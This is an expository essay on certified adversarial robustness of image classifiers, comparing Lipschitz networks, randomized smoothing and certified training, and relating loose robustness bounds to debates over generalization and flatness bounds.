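Suppose a classifier's boundary is a circle of radius 1. Inside the circle, the score $1-\|x\|$ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere except at the centre. At a point 0.5 from the centre, it certifies the true radius of 0.5. The score $(1-\|x\|^2)/2$ has the same boundary and is also 1-Lipschitz inside the circle, but its gradient has length $\|x\|$. It certifies only 0.375 at the same point, and only 0.5 at the centre, where the true radius is 1.

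A score can have a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere and still give loose certificates. The gradient of the earlier margin $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has length 1 everywhere except on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$, but its certificates near the corner were loose by a factor of up to $\sqrt2$. On the diagonal, lowering one coordinate leaves the maximum unchanged. The margin falls fastest when both coordinates are lowered equally, and even then it falls by only 0.71 per unit of distance. The result that Brau and colleagues cite therefore requires a smooth score whose gradient has length 1 throughout a region around the boundary, and it guarantees that the score equals the signed distance near the boundary.

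### What current 1-Lipschitz networks achieve

The table shows CIFAR-10 results from Hu and colleagues and from Lai and colleagues. AOL is an older network with nearly orthogonal layers. The "extra data" are generated images added to the training set.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Extra data | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
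| AOL | 136 | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 512 | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Ordinary networks exceed 95% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, so the best network in the table loses a few points of accuracy in exchange for its certificates. Networks trained without extra data lose at least 10 points. AOL loses more than 20, but it has the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 among the networks trained without extra data.

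Making LipNeXt four times larger without extra data improved its accuracy on unaltered pictures but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small training set. When generated pictures were added, larger networks improved at all three radii. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that doubling the training data adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. Some of the remaining shortfall therefore comes from too little data rather than from loose bounds.

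The loss of accuracy is larger on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies about 76% of unaltered test pictures correctly. A LipNeXt network with 2 billion weights classified 57.0% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255. BRONet, with 86 million weights and extra data, reached 52.3% and 40.7%. When Hu and colleagues trained the same LipNeXt design for a radius of 1, about seven times larger, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 41.0%, and its certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%.

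These networks have much tighter certificates than ordinary networks, but a gap remains. On Lai and colleagues' smaller CIFAR-10 network, about a third of the pictures that survived AutoAttack at 108/255 had no certificate.

### Getting a Lipschitz bound from noise

Randomized smoothing gives a Lipschitz bound without constraining the layers. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each copy and returns the most frequent answer. The result is a new, "smoothed" classifier, and the certificate applies to this classifier instead of the original network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that its answer cannot change within the L2 radius

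$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities that the network returns the top class and the runner-up on a noisy copy. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.99 becomes 2.33 and 0.01 becomes $-2.33$. With $\sigma=0.5$, two classes and $p_A=0.99$, the certified radius is $0.25\times4.65$, or about 1.16.

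Brau and colleagues derive the same formula as a Lipschitz certificate. If each class's score is $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, moving the input changes that score by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, whatever the original network does. The difference between two scores therefore changes by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit, which is 4 in the example, and dividing the margin of 4.65 by 4 gives 1.16 again. The constant depends only on the noise, so it can be found without analysing the layers. More noise makes the constant smaller but also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

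The certified radius is exact if the original classifier is linear. Suppose its boundary is 1.16 away from the input. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 then crosses the boundary about 1% of the time, so $p_A=0.99$ and the formula gives 1.16. Cohen and colleagues proved that the linear classifier is the worst case. For any perturbation longer than $R$, some classifier has the same two probabilities at the input but changes its smoothed answer under the perturbation, so nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone.

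In this sense the bound is tight, but it can still be very loose for a particular network. Suppose the input is a single number and a network answers "dog" only in an interval of width 0.0125 centred on the input, and "cat" everywhere else. With $\sigma=0.5$, about 1% of the noisy copies land in the interval, so the smoothed classifier answers "cat" with $p_A=0.99$ and a certified radius of 1.16. Moving the input away from the interval only makes "dog" rarer, so the smoothed classifier answers "cat" everywhere and its true radius is infinite.

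Cohen and colleagues also measured the looseness by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier beyond its certified radii. Their attack succeeded on 17% of the pictures within 1.5 times the certified radius and on 53% within twice that radius. The looseness factor was therefore at most 2 for about half the pictures, and the attack gave no upper limit for the rest.

### The cost of sampling, and a use for the network's own slope

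A computer can only estimate $p_A$ from a finite number of noisy copies, and this limits the radius it can certify. Suppose all $n$ copies receive the same answer. With an allowed error probability of $\alpha$, the best lower limit on $p_A$ known to Cohen and colleagues is $\alpha^{1/n}$, so the certified radius is at most

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n}).$$

For $\sigma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.001$ and 100,000 copies, the certified radius cannot exceed about 1.91, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer and therefore has an infinite true radius. Using 10 million copies raises this cap only to about 2.41. If the true $p_A$ is 0.99, however, estimating it from 100,000 copies typically reduces the certified radius of 1.16 by less than 0.02.

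In 2019, smoothing took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture using 100,000 noisy copies, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network needs a single run. But smoothing can use any network. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of 500 sampled ImageNet pictures at a radius of 1, with 57% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The corresponding figures for LipNeXt are lower, at 22.4% and 41.0%, but its guarantee does not depend on random samples.

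Delattre and colleagues improved the estimation step. Many implementations replace $p_B$ with $1-p_A$, which gives no certificate if $p_A$ is below one half. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.4$ and $p_B=0.1$, the full formula still certifies a radius of 0.26. However, it requires limits on all class probabilities at once, and the usual statistical correction for 1,000 classes makes each limit very loose. Delattre and colleagues first use a small sample to group the unlikely classes, which typically leaves 3 to 5 groups to correct for.

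They also use the original network's Lipschitz constant. The worst case in Cohen and colleagues' proof is a classifier whose probability for the top class jumps from 1 to 0 at the boundary. If that probability has Lipschitz constant $L$, it needs a distance of at least $1/L$ to fall from 1 to 0, so the smoothed score also changes more slowly. For $L=4$ and $\sigma=0.12$, this constraint lowers the greatest possible slope of $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ at $p=0.5$ from 8.33 to about 7.04, which enlarges the radius of an input near the boundary by about 18%. With $\sigma=0.5$, the gain is only about 1%, because the noise spreads over a much wider distance than $1/L$.

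In an experiment on CIFAR-10, this correction moved the estimated robust accuracy of a LiResNet closer to its accuracy under attack. The corrected radii aren't certificates, because Delattre and colleagues estimated $L$ with a gradient search that may miss the steepest slope. The theorem also needs a constant that holds wherever the noise can land, not only near the input. A valid product bound doesn't help for an ordinary network because it is too large. For one ResNet-110 trained with noise, it was about $10^{12}$, which allows the output to fall over a distance of about $10^{-12}$, practically a jump. Delattre and colleagues present the result as an explanation of the gap, and note that their attack, which did not target the smoothed classifier directly, probably overstated that classifier's robustness.

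### Tighter bounds can train worse networks

Certified training uses a bound during training as well as afterwards. The program computes the worst scores that the bound allows within the chosen radius and adjusts the weights to improve them. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known pattern in which training with a tighter bound produces a worse network.

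They trained the same MNIST network with five relaxations for L-infinity perturbations of 0.3. To measure tightness, they applied each relaxation to one ordinary network, plotted how many images it certified at each perturbation size, and took the area under the curve. A larger area means a tighter relaxation.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
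| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Interval bound propagation (IBP) ignores how the units depend on each other. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, for example, it allows $x-x$ to be anything from $-1$ to $1$. IBP is therefore very loose on an ordinary network, but it certified 86.8% of the pictures on the network trained with it, because training had changed that network to suit the bound.

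If training always found the best weights, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse than a looser one, because it would certify at least as many pictures using the looser one's best weights. Jovanović and colleagues prove this and note that hBox gave a worse result than IBP despite being strictly tighter. They conclude that gradient-based training finds worse weights with the tighter relaxations, and they identify two reasons.

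One problem is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. CROWN bounds a ReLU from below by either $0$ or its input $x$, depending on whether the input range extends further below or above zero. If the range is from $-1$ to $0.99$, the lower bound is $0$, but if the range is from $-1$ to $1.01$, it is $x$, which can be as low as $-1$. The gradient does not indicate that such a jump is near. The CROWN-IBP (R) and hBox bounds also have jumps.

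The other problem is sensitivity. In DeepZ, the slopes of the bounding lines depend on the ranges computed in earlier layers, so the loss can curve sharply as the weights change. The gradient is then informative only for very small steps. IBP has neither problem. Jovanović and colleagues tried modifying the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often made another worse.

Loose bounds are not always better for training. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* that the paradox disappeared for L2 perturbations and for small L-infinity perturbations, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10. In these settings, a method based on DeepZ, the tightest relaxation they compared, gave the best results on CIFAR-10, while IBP and a faster version of IBP gave the worst.

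### Certified training compared with adversarial training

De Bartolomeis and colleagues also compared certified training with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures and provides no certificate. Certified training usually had higher error, both on unaltered pictures and under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the best certified method's error was up to 25 points higher on unaltered pictures and up to 15 points higher under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, the differences were up to 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST with L-infinity perturbations of 0.1, where the best certified method had lower error under attack.

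AutoAttack may miss adversarial examples, so the adversarially trained networks could be less robust than they appear. An experiment with artificial data avoided this problem. The two classes lay in ten dimensions on concentric spheres whose radii differed by 20, and perturbations of up to 5 were allowed along a few fixed directions, so a search along each direction could determine the error under attack exactly. Networks from certified training still had an error up to 45 points higher than adversarially trained ones. A boundary midway between the spheres would classify every perturbed point correctly, so the task itself was not too hard.

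De Bartolomeis and colleagues propose an explanation based on the ReLUs that some allowed perturbation might switch on or off, which are the main source of looseness in the relaxations. The size of the perturbations and the closeness of the classes affect the number of these ReLUs, and the disadvantage of certified training grew as perturbations got larger and classes got closer. The comparison did not include 1-Lipschitz networks, whose certificates don't depend on the input ranges of individual ReLUs.

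## What can be concluded from a loose bound?

A valid certificate gives a lower bound on the true radius, even if the bound is loose. If a picture has a certified radius of 0.05, no perturbation shorter than that changes its predicted label, whether the true radius is 0.06 or 6. That bound is enough for someone who needs protection only up to 0.03.

Only a successful attack, or a proof that one exists, shows that a model is fragile. A small certified radius is not evidence of fragility. For example, Singla and Feizi's four-layer network without a curvature penalty had no certificates at a radius of 0.5, yet attacks of that size failed on most test images.

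### Is a certified answer a secure one?

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security, mainly because a certified radius bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that other label may be the correct one. If an attacker alters a picture of a cat until the network calls it a truck, the altered picture can have a certificate too, and the nearest differently labelled point may be a picture that the network correctly calls a cat.

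An extreme example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 at every input. With noise of standard deviation 0.5, the formula for randomized smoothing gives it a certified radius of about 0.34 everywhere. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time.

A certificate helps against an attacker whose limit we know. Suppose the attacker can change a picture by a distance of at most 0.14, and the network labels the picture it receives "truck" with a certified radius of 0.30. The original picture lies within 0.14 of the received one, so the network would have given it the same label. That label may be wrong, but the attacker did not cause the error. If the certified radius were 0.10, the original could lie outside it, and the certificate could not rule out that the attacker had changed the label. A looser bound therefore gives this assurance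 for fewer inputs.

Certified accuracy does take correctness into account, because the labels of the test pictures are known.

On Singla and Feizi's network, no image had a certificate at radius 0.5, so the absence of a certificate did not distinguish the images whose predicted class an attack could change from the rest. For loose bounds, it is therefore hard to accept Cullen and colleagues' suggestion that the absence of a certificate may now be the only reliable, actionable information a certificate scheme provides.

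Their objection about norms is stronger. An L2 certificate also covers L1 perturbations of the same size, but on images it covers L-infinity perturbations only if they are far smaller. An attacker may also rotate or shift a picture, which the usual certificates are unlikely to cover. An attacker who can read the certificates also learns where not to search, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

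The case for certificates rests on the record of other defences. Brau and colleagues describe how researchers commonly propose a defence and show that it works against known attacks, only for stronger or better-tuned attacks to weaken it. A valid certificate can't fail in that way because it covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. Cullen and colleagues accept this, and agree that partial protection improves security, but they worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They call for research on whether users behave this way but present none of their own.

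### Comparing two models

People often compare certified radii to decide which of two models is more robust. The true radius is the certified radius times the looseness factor, so the comparison depends on how much that factor can vary between models. If model A has a certified radius of 0.10 at some input and model B has 0.05, B is still more robust there if its looseness factor is more than twice A's.

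| Possible looseness factors | True radius of A | True radius of B | Is A more robust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.10 to 1.00 | 0.05 to 0.50 | unknown |
| 3 to 4 | 0.30 to 0.40 | 0.15 to 0.20 | yes |

If looseness factors range from 1 to 10, A's bound could be loose by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 8, which would make the true radii 0.20 and 0.40. In general, a larger certified radius implies a larger true radius only if the ratio of the certified radii exceeds the ratio of the largest possible looseness factor to the smallest. In the first row, the certified radii differ by a factor of 2 and the looseness factors by a factor of up to 10. In the second row, the looseness factors differ by a factor of at most 4/3.

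For comparing models, then, consistent looseness matters more than tightness. A bound that is always loose by a factor between 100 and 110 can order any two models whose certified radii differ by more than 10%. A bound that is loose by a factor between 1 and 1.5 is far tighter, but the radii must differ by more than 50% for it to guarantee the correct order.

In practice, the range of these factors is rarely known. Zhang and Frank's ratios, mostly between 2 and 5, are upper limits on the factors, which could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 5. One certified radius would then have to be more than five times the other to show that its true radius is also larger.

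Attacking the model with the smaller certified radius can show which of two models is more robust at an input, even if we don't know how loose the bounds are. If model A's certified radius is larger than the size of a perturbation that makes model B misclassify the input, A is more robust at that input. This settles the earlier comparison between the 1-Lipschitz network and ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image.

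Comparisons are riskiest when the models were trained differently, because training can change how loose the bound is as well as how robust the model is. Singla and Feizi's penalty made the average radius that their method certified on four-layer networks 233 times as large. The true average radius can't have grown that much. CROWN certified an average of 0.195 without the penalty, so the true average was at least that, and 233 times 0.195 is about 45, but no two MNIST images are more than 28 apart in L2. At least part of the gain therefore came from a tighter bound.

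### From a bound to an explanation

The formula for a certified radius contains properties of the model, such as its margin, its steepest slope, its curvature or, in the 2026 bound, the flatness of its loss. The presence of a property in the formula does not by itself show that the property is what makes a model robust.

A valid bound establishes a sufficient condition for robustness. A large enough margin with a small enough slope guarantees a given radius, whatever the architecture or training method. Bounds also suggest what might explain a network's robustness, because the proof identifies a few of the many quantities computable from the weights that would guarantee robustness if they were favourable enough.

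A bound can also suggest whether the true radius grows or shrinks as some quantity changes, and with what exponent, which can then be tested. Dividing the slope bound $L$ by four makes the Lipschitz certificate four times as large, whereas dividing the curvature bound $K$ by four at most doubles the second-order certificate. Neither theorem implies that the *true* radius changes in this way, because that also requires the looseness factor to stay constant, which has to be checked by experiment. If the measured exponent is different, the theorem still holds, but its formula does not describe how the true radius changes.

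Finally, a bound can serve as a training objective. Singla and Feizi's penalty on $K$ raised both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, so training to lower even a very loose bound can make a classifier more robust.

A loose bound can't show that a property is necessary for robustness. At the origin, the earlier margin $1-x_1+10\,|x_2|$ has a true radius of 1 despite its slope of about 10, because the steep part leads away from the boundary. A model can therefore be robust without the gentle slope needed for a large certified radius.

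A loose bound also cannot show that a property is the main cause of robustness. Suppose one model has a true radius of 1.0 and a certified radius of 0.02, while another has a true radius of 0.1 and a certified radius of 0.01. The first model is ten times as robust, but its certified radius is only twice as large. The remaining factor of 5 is a difference in looseness (the true radius is 50 times the certified radius for the first model and 10 times for the second), so it comes from something that is not in the formula.

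### An invariance test

The true radius depends only on which label the classifier gives to each input, so a quantity that changes while every predicted label stays the same cannot by itself explain resistance to label changes.

The margin and the Lipschitz constant both fail this test, because multiplying all scores by ten multiplies every margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten but changes no label. The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant stays the same.

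The product of the layers' norms can differ between two networks even when their scores are identical, so a larger product does not show that a network is less robust. In the earlier example, the two misaligned matrices compute the same function as a single identity layer, but the product is 100 for the two matrices and 1 for the identity layer.

Even the margin divided by the exact Lipschitz constant can fail. For example, the two earlier scores with a circular boundary, $1-\|x\|$ and $(1-\|x\|^2)/2$, assign the same labels but certify different radii at the same point.

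A quantity that fails the test may still be useful combined with others, as the margin is once we know the Lipschitz constant. It may also matter during training, because a penalty on the product of the norms can lead to a different function, with different labels and different true radii. The test rules out only the claim that the value of such a quantity on a finished network explains that network's robustness.

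### The same dispute about generalization

Researchers have long argued about loose bounds on a related question, how well neural networks generalize. A network can have many more weights than training examples and can even fit random labels, but after training on real labels it usually does well on new examples. A generalization bound is a proved upper limit on the error on new examples, computed without those examples. A bound is vacuous if it allows an error as high as guessing would give.

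Many theorists accepted that bounds based on the size of the weights explained generalization at least "qualitatively". Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, computed leading bounds of this kind for normally trained networks and found them vacuous. They argued that nonvacuous bounds are logically necessary to explain generalization, and set out to compute some.

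Their method bounds the error of a randomised network, which draws its weights from a distribution $Q$ each time it answers. In a simplified form, the bound is

$$e\ \le\ \hat e+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}}.$$

In this PAC-Bayes bound, $e$ is the error on new examples, $\hat e$ is the error on the $m$ training examples, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. $P$ is a distribution chosen before seeing the data, and the KL term measures how far $Q$ is from $P$. If the weights can vary widely without causing errors, $Q$ can be broad and the KL term stays small.

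Dziugaite and Roy tested the bound on 55,000 MNIST images, with digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. For a network trained on random labels, the KL term was 201,131. The square root alone is then 1.35, and since an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. It should be vacuous here, because the network misclassified about half of the new images. With the true labels, the KL term for the same architecture was 5,144. The simplified formula then gives an error bound of about 24%, and the sharper version they used gives 16.1%.

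Across six architectures trained on true labels, the bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, while the measured errors of the randomised networks were all between 3.2% and 3.5%. The bounds were still good enough to distinguish real learning from memorised random labels, because the difference between the two was far larger than any variation in looseness. They could not be used to rank the six networks, since the one with the lowest measured error had the second-highest bound. Dziugaite and Roy claimed only to have demonstrated nontrivial generalization, and wrote that they could not entirely explain its magnitude.

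### Bounds that move the wrong way

A loose bound might still be informative if it rose and fell with the error. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* by varying the number of training examples, $m$. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, but two well-known bounds based on weight norms grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$.

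With ten times as much data, the error therefore fell to about 37% of its earlier value, while the bounds became almost five times as large. The bounds contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, which grew roughly in proportion to $m$. This same product makes Lipschitz certificates loose. Nagarajan and Kolter trained on one image at a time in this experiment, and report that the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

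Older bounds based on counting weights do shrink as the amount of data $m$ grows, in proportion to $m^{-0.5}$, which is close to the observed exponent. But they are vacuous for such networks, and they are the same for real and random labels because they depend only on the architecture and $m$. A roughly correct exponent is therefore not enough for an explanation either.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that a bound can be loose because of the method used to prove it. Many bounds rest on uniform convergence, which limits the gap between training error and true error for all classifiers in a set at once. They constructed cases where training produces only classifiers with small test error, yet any two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous, even when the set contains only those classifiers. A Lipschitz certificate is loose in a similar way when it applies the steepest slope in a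 region to the whole path.

The largest comparison of candidate explanations gave a mixed result. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks and computed over 40 measures. Their main experiment, on CIFAR-10, used 2,187 combinations of seven settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rate, with three choices for each. For each measure they calculated Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the measure ranks the networks exactly by the gap between training and test error, 0 if the ranking is unrelated to the gap, and $-1$ if it is exactly reversed.

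| Measure | $\tau$ over all networks | Average when one setting changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral bound's $\tau$ of $-0.537$ means it ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly. It is still a valid upper limit, but someone using it to choose between two networks would usually have picked the worse one. The sharpness measures, which are based on how much the training error rises when the weights change, ordered 70% to 74% of pairs correctly. Some of them derive from the PAC-Bayes bound, so their success is the best argument for taking loose bounds seriously as a source of candidate measures.

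The last column of the table controls for the possibility that a change in depth alters both the measure and the generalization gap, without the measure itself affecting the gap. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure of depth alone would reach a $\tau$ of 0.362 over all networks, close to the path norm's, but would average only 0.11 when one setting changes at a time. They describe their controls as a small step towards identifying causes. The original sharpness bound ranked networks the wrong way when only the dropout rate changed, with a score of $-0.359$.

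Penalising a measure during training is an imperfect test of whether it matters. The penalty may make training harder, so a poor result doesn't necessarily count against the measure. Ordinary training may also keep the measure low already, in which case the penalty would add nothing even if the measure mattered. Both problems also apply to penalties on curvature or slope.

### Can a generalization bound always be tight?

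Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that some of this looseness is unavoidable for bounds that depend only on the training set, the learned classifier and the set of classifiers it came from. The result applies when the classifiers in that set can fit any labelling of a collection of pictures at least twice as large as the training set.

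The proof compares two cases in which a classifier is trained on half of a collection of pictures, each with one of two possible labels. In the first case, the classifier matches the true labels everywhere, so its error is zero. In the second, the true labels agree with the classifier on the training half but are random on the other half, so it is wrong on about a quarter of the whole collection. The training set and the classifier are the same in both cases, so the bound must be the same too, and it is at least 12.5 percentage points away from the true error in one of them.

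Gastpar and colleagues show that this happens for a large share of the combinations of training method and labelling. Taking the training method into account helps only partly, because a method that learns certain families of functions well can't also have a bound that is tight for every data distribution. They recommend that researchers who propose new bounds state the distributions or training methods for which the bounds should be tight. They also present the opposing view that tightness in every case is unimportant, because anyone can check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network.

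This impossibility does not apply to certified radii. The error on new examples depends on labels that are not in the training set. The true radius depends only on the network, which is fully known, so the obstacle to finding the radius is the amount of computation required.

### Does a tight bound explain more?

Defenders of bounds have since made some of them much tighter by compressing networks. If a short description of a network's weights fits the training data, the fit is unlikely to be luck, because there are few short descriptions. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) concludes that compression alone is enough to explain many generalization properties of neural networks.

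Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended this to language models with billions of weights. They started from models that reinforcement learning had trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They then trained a second copy of each base model to imitate the result while changing very few numbers, as few as one in the extreme case. On average the change to the weights was 14,796 times more compressible, and the copies kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy. If the change takes $C$ bits to describe, the guaranteed accuracy is roughly the training accuracy minus

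$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 10,000 training problems, $\delta=0.05$ and a hypothetical change of 100 bits, this subtracts 6.4 percentage points. A change 14,796 times as long would subtract more than 700 points, so the bound would be vacuous. Zhu and colleagues obtained bounds within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy.

Critics reply that a tight bound does not necessarily explain why a network generalizes. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) examined the 2022 compression bound. The compressed networks made many errors on their own training data, although modern networks often make almost none. These errors accounted for most of the bound, and the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of data or between data sets. Zhang and Louis argue that the bound may reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalizes.

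The argument from short descriptions still holds for the compressed network, but whether it applies to the more accurate original is an open question. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) raises the same doubt about guarantees for modified models. Zhu and colleagues' guarantees also cover the compressed copies, which people could use in place of the originals with some loss of accuracy.

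Zhang and Louis also applied the invariance test. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the overall scale of the preceding weights. They proved that two different training schedules for such networks give exactly the same predictions at every step, although the weights grow far larger under one schedule. Measures that depend on weight size can therefore rise by orders of magnitude with no change in test error.

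Ordinary changes had similar effects. For a ResNet-50 trained on pictures of clothing, switching the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, changed the path norm from about 100,000 to about 0.1 but barely affected the test error. A PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it had nearly the same value for MNIST as for CIFAR-10, which is much harder.

Defenders can answer that a measure should respond to the optimiser, because different optimisers can produce different classifiers. Zhang and Louis agree when the predictions change, and object only when the measure changes a lot while the predictions and the test error stay essentially the same. Their preferred alternative depends on how likely random weights are to fit the training data. It ranked the data sets correctly, but it doesn't depend on the optimiser, so it can't explain why one way of training works better than another.

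## What does the flatness bound of 2026 say?

A network's loss is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely raise it, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Measures of sharpness did well in Jiang and colleagues' comparison of what predicts generalization, and researchers have long suspected that flatness also makes networks robust. In *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026) derived a bound relating flatness to robustness. They wrote that it is "not intended as practically tight guarantees".

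Flatness describes how little the loss changes when the weights change, whereas an attacker changes the input. In a linear model the two changes can have the same effect. If the weight is 3 and the input is 2, the score is $3\times2=6$, and raising either one by 10% gives 6.6. So if the loss barely responds to one change, it barely responds to the other. A deep network is not linear in its input, so deriving the bound takes several more steps.

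### Relative sharpness

Walter and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $\phi$, which is every layer except the last, and the last layer itself. The feature extractor turns a picture $x$ into a list of $m$ numbers, its features. The last layer multiplies the features by a weight matrix $w$ to give $k$ class scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_k$ by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the correct class's probability. The loss is 0.01 if that probability is 99% and 0.69 if it is 50%.

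Relative sharpness is

$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H),$$

where $\|w\|^2$ is the sum of the squared weights in the last layer and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss in those weights. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, adds up the curvature along each individual weight. A low $\kappa$ means a flat loss.

For a single picture, the trace has a simple formula. The loss has curvature $p_j(1-p_j)$ along the score of class $j$, and that score changes by $\phi_i$ per unit of the weight connecting it to feature $i$. The curvature along that weight is therefore $p_j(1-p_j)\phi_i^2$. Adding up over all the weights gives

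$$\kappa=\|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_{j=1}^{k}p_j(1-p_j).$$

The sum at the end measures the network's uncertainty. With two classes, it is 0.5 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.18 for 90% and 10%, and about 0.02 for 99% and 1%. If $\|w\|^2=4$ and $\|\phi(x)\|^2=25$, the relative sharpness in these three cases is 50, 18 and about 2. The formula does not include the correct label, so the loss can be just as flat when the network is confidently wrong as when it is confidently right.

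The weight norm corrects a defect of the plain trace. If we multiply the last layer's weights by 10 and divide every feature by 10, the scores stay the same, but the trace falls to a hundredth. The factor $\|w\|^2$ grows a hundredfold and cancels the change. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (Petzka, Kamp and colleagues, 2021) introduced the original measure, which also contains the dot products between different classes' weights. Walter and colleagues use a simplified version that is never smaller than the original. This version can still change if the rescaling differs between features.

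Petzka and colleagues designed relative flatness to explain generalization. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in 110 ways, and relative flatness correlated more strongly with the gap between training and test loss than the plain trace or three other measures did. In their theory, they assume that the correct label stays the same in a neighbourhood of each example's features. In an experiment with artificial data, the correlation disappeared when that assumption failed. Researchers who study adversarial examples make a similar assumption, since the perturbations are supposed to be too small to change what a picture shows.

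### From a changed input to a changed loss

Suppose the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant $L$, and every picture's feature vector has length at least $r$. An input change of size $\delta$ then moves the feature vector by at most $L\delta$, which is at most a fraction $\Delta=L\delta/r$ of its length. With $L=10$, $r=5$ and $\delta=0.001$, the vector moves by at most 0.01, or 0.2% of its length.

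The next step turns the feature change into a weight change. Whatever direction the features move in, some orthogonal matrix $A$ rotates the original feature vector into that direction. The features of the altered picture $\xi$ are therefore $\phi(x)+\Delta A\phi(x)$, and because the last layer is linear,

$$w\,\phi(\xi)=(w+\Delta\,wA)\,\phi(x).$$

The scores of the altered picture are the ones that the original picture would get from a network with slightly different last-layer weights.

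A Taylor expansion in the weights then limits how much the loss can rise:

$$\ell(\xi)-\ell(x)\ \le\ \Delta\,\|w\|\,\|\nabla_w\ell\|+\tfrac12\Delta^2\kappa+R.$$

The first term comes from the slope of the loss. Walter and colleagues drop it for a network at a minimum of the loss. Opazo (2026) has since challenged the bound's validity in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*.

The second term relies on this Hessian having no negative curvature in any direction, so the curvature in one direction cannot exceed the trace, which is the total over all of them. The trace can be much larger than the curvature it bounds. With ten equally likely classes, it is nine times the largest curvature in any direction.

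Covering the worst direction also makes the bound much larger. Petzka and colleagues considered feature changes in random directions and found an average rise of about $\Delta^2\kappa/(2m)$ over the training set. The worst-case term is $m$ times as large, and $m$ is often in the hundreds. A guarantee can't use the average because an attacker chooses the direction.

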